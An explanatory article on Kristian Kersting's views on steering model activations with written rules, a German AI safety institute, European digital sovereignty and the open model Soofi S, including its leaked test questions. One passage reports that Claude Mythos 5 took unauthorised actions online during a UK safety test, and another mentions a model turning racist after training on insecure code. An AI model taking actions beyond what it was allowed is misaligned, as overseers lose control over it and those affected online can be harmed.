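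Kersting's second example was recent work that applies logical knowledge to activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. He was probably referring to *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025), a method he helped develop. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these features match concepts that people recognise. The researchers use labelled examples to work out which features go with a concept such as "bridge", and how strong the signal must be for the concept to count as present.

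When the model then reads a sentence about a bridge in San Francisco, the system marks "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" as true. Under a rule written by a person, the three together mean "Golden Gate Bridge", so the system adds that conclusion. It keeps applying rules until nothing new follows. Finally, it can strengthen or weaken a concept's activations, which pushes the model's answer towards or away from the conclusion.

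The researchers tested this on logic puzzles that take one, three or five steps to solve. Guessing gives about 50%.

| System | One step | Three steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 51.0% | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| The same model with rules | 95.0% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 74.4% | 66.4% |

The small model with rules does not get worse as the puzzles get longer, as one would expect of logic. The comparison with GPT-4o is uneven because the researchers gave the rules of each puzzle to the logic program, while GPT-4o had to find and apply them in the text. The result shows that the system can recognise the right concepts and steer the model to the answer, but it does not show that the model has learned to reason.

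The safety test is closer to what the journalist had asked. It used about 3,000 texts and 14 categories of harm, with simple rules such as "if terrorism, then unsafe". The system recognised unsafe content with a balanced accuracy of 57.9% when it used single features without the new method, and 83.0% with the best version of the method. Results ranged from 95% for animal abuse to 62% for misinformation, for which the underlying network seems to have no clear feature. The test measures only whether the system recognises unsafe text, not whether the rules would stop a model from writing it.

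Lauscher, whose own group works on controlling models through dimensions of value, agreed with Kersting that this is possible to a degree. But she objected that such methods are brittle. They have a significant effect in the situations that researchers test, but can change other behaviour unexpectedly. She gave the example of a model that made racist statements after researchers trained it on insecure program code. The activation method's own results show a milder brittleness. In a puzzle about coloured trains, Llama's accuracy with rules fell from 74.7% to 62.7% when the text described red as "coloured like a tomato" instead of naming it, though this was still twice its accuracy without the rules.

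Kersting conceded that rules are not always the solution. He gave the example of trying to write down every condition for a car to start. There must be fuel, the battery must work, nothing may block the exhaust, and the list never ends. Researchers in classical AI call this the qualification problem. Values are even harder to write down because, as Lauscher added, people are not consistent about their own, and a pluralistic society first has to agree on what it wants. Kersting concluded that systems also have to learn from the real world and sometimes make mistakes there. This brings him closer to Geiping than their exchange suggested. Written rules can correct a trained model at particular points, but the training still has to cover everything that nobody thought to write down.

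### A safety institute and a better-informed public

Kersting and Lauscher both want outsiders to test AI systems, so that Germany doesn't have to rely on what companies choose to publish. Kersting called for a German AI safety institute modelled on Britain's. He believed the decision to create one had already been made but its location was still undecided. He said it should be located where the expertise is, with a network of other places to fill the gaps.

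The British example supports Kersting, but the August incident happened during a test in which the UK institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic, the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Kersting had asked at the briefing why anyone who fears that a system might do harm is allowed to connect it to the internet at all. A German institute would face the same question, because a test without internet access is safer but less realistic. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep cybersecurity tests offline by default, state clearly what is off limits and monitor each run as it happens. An institute would need the staff and computers to do this, as well as the authority to ask companies for access.

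He also wants people to understand AI better, above all politicians, who have to make decisions about it. In 2019 Springer published *Wie Maschinen lernen* ("How Machines Learn"), an early attempt to help, which he edited with Christoph Lampert and Constantin Rothkopf. It explains the methods of machine learning without formulas, using a character called Lisa. The book is a sensible starting point for a politician new to the subject, but it came out three years before ChatGPT, and in 2026 journalists mostly asked Kersting about language models that act on their own for days at a time.

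## What does he want for open models and for Europe?

Kersting wants Europe to build its own AI models and adapt open ones from elsewhere, instead of only paying for access to American systems. This goal is usually called digital sovereignty, the ability of a country or region to build and run key technology without depending on foreign suppliers. He has held this view since at least early 2025. A decision in Washington in June 2026 made the goal more urgent, and the German model Soofi S now provides a way to test his view.

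### From Europe's strengths to lost access

In March 2025, Kersting was optimistic that Europe could keep up with the US and China in AI (Lüber, 2025, *We are at the very forefront of research*). He said that Europe had valuable industrial data and excellent researchers, and that it was learning faster than either rival how to turn AI into concrete applications. He added that it had lacked the will to take risks and that its supercomputers were still behind American ones.

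He also questioned whether building ever bigger models was the best approach. Many companies just want to answer customer enquiries or check forms, and developers can often split such work among smaller systems. He said that adding two and two takes far less capacity than solving the climate crisis. He still thought that some projects, such as simulating a human cell, would need a large model.

He cited four German companies, Celonis, Black Forest Labs, Helsing and Aleph Alpha, as evidence that Europe leads in applications. They show that Germany can produce successful AI firms, but not that Europe is ahead of countries with many more such firms.

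Kersting told Lüber that it would be negligent not to regulate AI sensibly, but he also warned against overregulation. He expected demand to grow for systems that are well regulated and therefore reliable.

In May 2025 he called sovereign European AI vital. That September he described DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as "a sports car at half price". But in March he had warned against treating DeepSeek as a blueprint for Europe, because a hedge fund finances the company and even small models need computing power to train. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters. The company doesn't publish its training data, so users can't check what it left out.

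Europeans then lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw them by using export controls, which restrict what companies may supply abroad. Both were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Ermisch (2026), in *AI made in Germany*, reports that companies outside the US lost Claude Fable 5 overnight.

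At the August press briefing, Kersting said Europe did not have to be so dependent. According to the transcript from Science Media Center Germany, he suggested starting with the open models that already exist in China and the US. He also wanted people to stop equating AI with one very large, preferably American model. Developers can use large models to help train small, specialised ones, and many tasks don't require a language model at all.

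A downloaded model would have kept working through June, so this is a sensible precaution. But it only protects access to versions already downloaded. Europe would still depend on foreign companies to publish newer versions, and on good large models to train the small ones.

Kersting's account of the cause is less convincing. He said Europe was heading towards being unable to use the best models because it talked only about whether they were safe. But the June withdrawal was an American decision, and European caution had no part in it. He also asked why the US, or an American company, would want Europe to become strong in AI, and this argument fits the events better.

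Kersting wants expertise above all. He complained that Germans first lament that they have no model and then that they don't have the best one. He compared them to 84 million national football coaches who comment from the sidelines, and said he would rather play. He also said China had shown that a country can catch up if it wants to.

### Soofi S, a German test case

Soofi S is a language model for German and English from a consortium of German research institutes and companies. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists Kersting as one of 12 advisers, not a core team member. Four of the 11 core members, including Lukas Helff and Ruben Härle, work at TU Darmstadt. Helff and Härle also worked on the lab's methods for adding rules to neural networks. The federal economics ministry contributed about 20 million euros, according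 to Ermisch.

The model has about 31.6 billion parameters but uses only 3.2 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), through a design called mixture of experts. In 23 of its 52 layers, a router picks six of 128 small sub-networks, or experts, for each token, and two more experts are always active. Processing a token therefore takes about as much calculation as in a model a tenth of the size. All the parameters still have to be in memory, which takes about 63 gigabytes at two bytes each.

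The design also saves memory in long conversations. Most language models store data about every earlier token in every layer and reread it all for each new token. In Soofi S, only six layers do this. The model stores about six kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 40,000 tokens takes roughly a quarter of a gigabyte. The dense models in the comparison, which use all their parameters for every token, need 11 to 53 times as much.

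Droste and colleagues measured the effect on a single Nvidia B200 chip with 32 conversations of that length running at once. Soofi S produced 4,820 tokens a second, about nine times as many as Ministral 3 14B, a dense model from the French company Mistral. For a firm that wants to run a model on its own hardware, this speed matters more than a benchmark score one or two points higher.

The consortium trained Soofi S on about 27 trillion tokens between 24 March and 13 May 2026, using up to 512 chips in Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich. German made up 7.2% of the training data in the first phase and 15.3% in the second. In the recipe the team started from, all non-English languages together made up about 5%.

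That recipe came from Nvidia. The consortium copied the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged, took much of its data from Nvidia's public collections, and trained on Nvidia chips. Soofi S is sovereign in the sense that Germans trained it in Germany and can run and change it there, but it depends on foreign suppliers. The approach is still close to Kersting's advice to start from what others have published and learn by building on it.

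The table shows results for the base models, before any training as assistants. The first three models are fully open, with published training data or detailed information about it, and the others are open-weight. All figures are percentages.

| Model | English average | German average | Coding tasks in German | Competition maths in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 70.1 | 79.1 | 84.2 | 56.0 |
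| Olmo 3 32B (US) | 67.3 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 48.5 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 62.4 | 72.8 | 50.9 | 29.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (US) | 68.3 | 74.9 | 79.9 | 58.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B (France) | 70.3 | 78.3 | 72.0 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B (US) | 70.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (China) | 74.6 | 81.6 | 79.0 | 76.5 |

Soofi S clearly beats its fully open rivals, especially in German. Against the open-weight models, it is about level with Gemma and Ministral but behind Qwen, which also activates only about three billion parameters per token. Europe already had a model of similar quality in Ministral, so Soofi S mainly adds speed and openness about its training.

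Nemotron is the most useful comparison because its architecture is identical. The consortium's data raised the German average by 4.2 points and the English average by 1.8. The score on a test of German language proficiency rose from 73.7 to 88.8. Scores for German competition maths and recall of general facts fell slightly. A small change to the data mix can evidently improve a model's performance in one language substantially, which supports Kersting's case for adapting existing recipes.

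Soofi S did less well on two other tests. On LBPP, a coding test designed to avoid questions that models may have seen in training, it scored 31.0, behind Nemotron (38.1), Qwen (32.4) and Olmo (32.1). Its lead on older coding tests may therefore be partly due to familiarity with that kind of question. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) also reports that Soofi S struggles to pick out the most frequent words in a long text. In texts longer than 32,000 tokens, it found about 3% of them, compared with 60 to 64% for Nemotron. The two models did about equally well on the other 12 long-text tasks.

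The lead among fully open models also dates from July. In September the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released six models with their training data and code, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

### The leaked test questions

Soon after the July launch, outside readers found test questions in the published training data. The consortium documented the problem in version 3 of its report.

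The team had deliberately included reworded practice material from 25 standard benchmarks to teach the model what such questions look like. It was supposed to come only from the benchmarks' training sets. But GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, has no training set, and Hugging Face stores all its questions under the default label "train". The team's software relied on that label, so reworded test questions got into the training data in English and German. A full check found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate Soofi S.

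In total, the practice material made up only about 0.05% of the data for the second phase, but a few hundred questions are enough to spoil a test. During training, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose from 32.3 to 43.4. Nobody noticed the problem because its scores on other tests were improving similarly.

The consortium removed GPQA from its evaluation and recalculated the averages for all 16 models. The Decoder reports that the ranking stayed the same. The averages in the table above exclude GPQA. But Droste and colleagues credit their training data for a 9.6-point gain over Nemotron on GPQA Diamond, and nobody can now tell how much of that gain came from the leak.

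Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the project's advisers, argued that the incident shows the open approach works, because outsiders could not have found the error without public data. Kersting made a similar point at the briefing, saying that mistakes had happened and that openness allowed the team to correct them. This is a good argument, since a company that keeps its data secret could make the same mistake without anyone finding out. However, openness helped only after the consortium had published its scores. Comparing the training data directly with the test questions would have caught the error earlier, and the team now does this automatically.

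It has also published about 152,000 individual results for others to check. The company ellamind confirmed the overall findings with test questions it had kept private. That is useful evidence, but it is not independent, because ellamind is a member of the consortium.

Critics also called Soofi S "overtrained". Under Google DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws, the recommended amount is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Soofi S had more than 800, or over 8,000 per active parameter. Michael Fromm, one of the technical leads, replied that the rule doesn't apply to mixture-of-experts models and that Nvidia had trained its own models on up to 25 trillion tokens.

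A simpler answer is that the rule shows how to get the best model from a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Training a small model for longer can pay for itself if many people use it. The gains eventually run out, and the consortium discarded a final training stage of 0.3 trillion tokens because it brought no clear improvement.

### Is Soofi S open yet?

The consortium has published its training recipe and a list of its data sources, including how much it took from each. Outsiders can rebuild about 99% of the data mix. The main exception is a licensed archive of 193 million German newspaper and trade-press articles, which the consortium is not allowed to share. Soofi S would satisfy the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which allows such exceptions, but not stricter proposals that require developers to share all their training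 data.

The model is less open than the documents. According to the Soofi consortium's project page, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, users have to accept access conditions before they can download the model during the beta phase. Soofi promises a permissive licence for the base model but had not yet issued one in August. One of the versions trained to reason was available only to selected partners, and Soofi says this version "is not an open release".

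The general release has been delayed. On 29 July, Deutschlandfunk's *Deutscher KI-Chatbot "Soofi" soll bald an den Start gehen* (2026) reported that the chatbot would go online in a few weeks. On 7 September, Ermisch wrote that the consortium was still preparing the release. There seems to have been no general release by early December, though the last clear report is from September.

Kersting said at the briefing that the team still could not release its model because nobody knew who had to take on which legal duties, but he did not name the duties. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork but still requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The summary should be easy for a team that has already listed its sources.

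When a dozen organisations build a model together and none is clearly its provider, it is harder to say who is responsible. That may be what he meant, and a small consortium will find such questions harder than a large company with its own lawyers. But the partners could settle part of this by contract. The model was also unfinished. In July, Soofi's *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models* still invited companies to test it, and the reasoning version was due to change in response to partners' feedback. Legal uncertainty probably contributed to the delay but is unlikely to be the only reason.

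### Cost, capability and misuse

Training a model like Soofi S is affordable. The run took about 253,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly one million euros at an assumed rental price of four euros per chip-hour. Competing with the best models is much more expensive. In 2025 Kersting contrasted investments of around half a billion euros in Europe with the tens of billions available to the largest American companies.

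Kersting argues that Germany should treat AI like high-energy physics, where governments decided that expensive experiments were worth paying for. The comparison works for research and training people, but less well for keeping up with industry, because AI chips go out of date much faster than particle accelerators. hessian.AI's supercomputer, for instance, uses a chip from 2020.

Soofi S also cannot replace the models that Europeans lost in June. The consortium compared it only with other open models of modest size, and even among these it came behind Qwen. Jonas Geiping said at the same briefing that Germany has no very capable systems. Companies could use a model like Soofi S to analyse contracts or technical documents without risking a sudden cut-off. They would still depend on American suppliers for the long, difficult tasks that the best closed models can do on their own.

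The objection about misuse applies to open models in general. Nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them. This protects a European company from a foreign government, but it also prevents a developer from withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous. Users can remove a model's safety training and run it without monitoring. The base version of Soofi S has had no safety training, and Soofi advises against using it directly as an assistant.

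Kersting did not address this at the briefing. The closest he came was the pizza argument, from which he concluded that governments can regulate where people use AI. Such rules are hard to enforce when a model runs on a private computer. Soofi S probably adds little risk, because stronger open-weight models such as Qwen are already available. The argument gets weaker as open models improve, and Kersting has not said whether he would keep the weights of a sufficiently capable model closed.

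### His own interests

In an interview with Lüber, Kersting named Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, as a success and defended its focus on smaller, more specific models. Lüber's note about him at the end of the interview describes him as a seed investor in Aleph Alpha and as head of a laboratory at TU Darmstadt that the company funds.

Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reports that the company has since presented Kolibri, a specialised language model for public administration and industry, and that it had recently announced an agreement with the Canadian company Cohere to build a transatlantic business for sovereign AI. It is not clear from the agreement what happened to the early investors' shares, so he may no longer hold the stake he had in March 2025.

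His institutions also benefit from public spending on the goal he argues for. TU Darmstadt, DFKI and hessian.AI all took part in Soofi, and the federal and state governments fund the Reasonable AI cluster. Further funding for larger Soofi models would probably go to some of the same institutions. Researchers normally believe in the work they seek money for, and anyone can check Kersting's case for open models against the June withdrawal and the Soofi S results. His claim that Europe leads in applying AI has much less evidence behind it, and his connection to one of his four examples is a reason for more caution.
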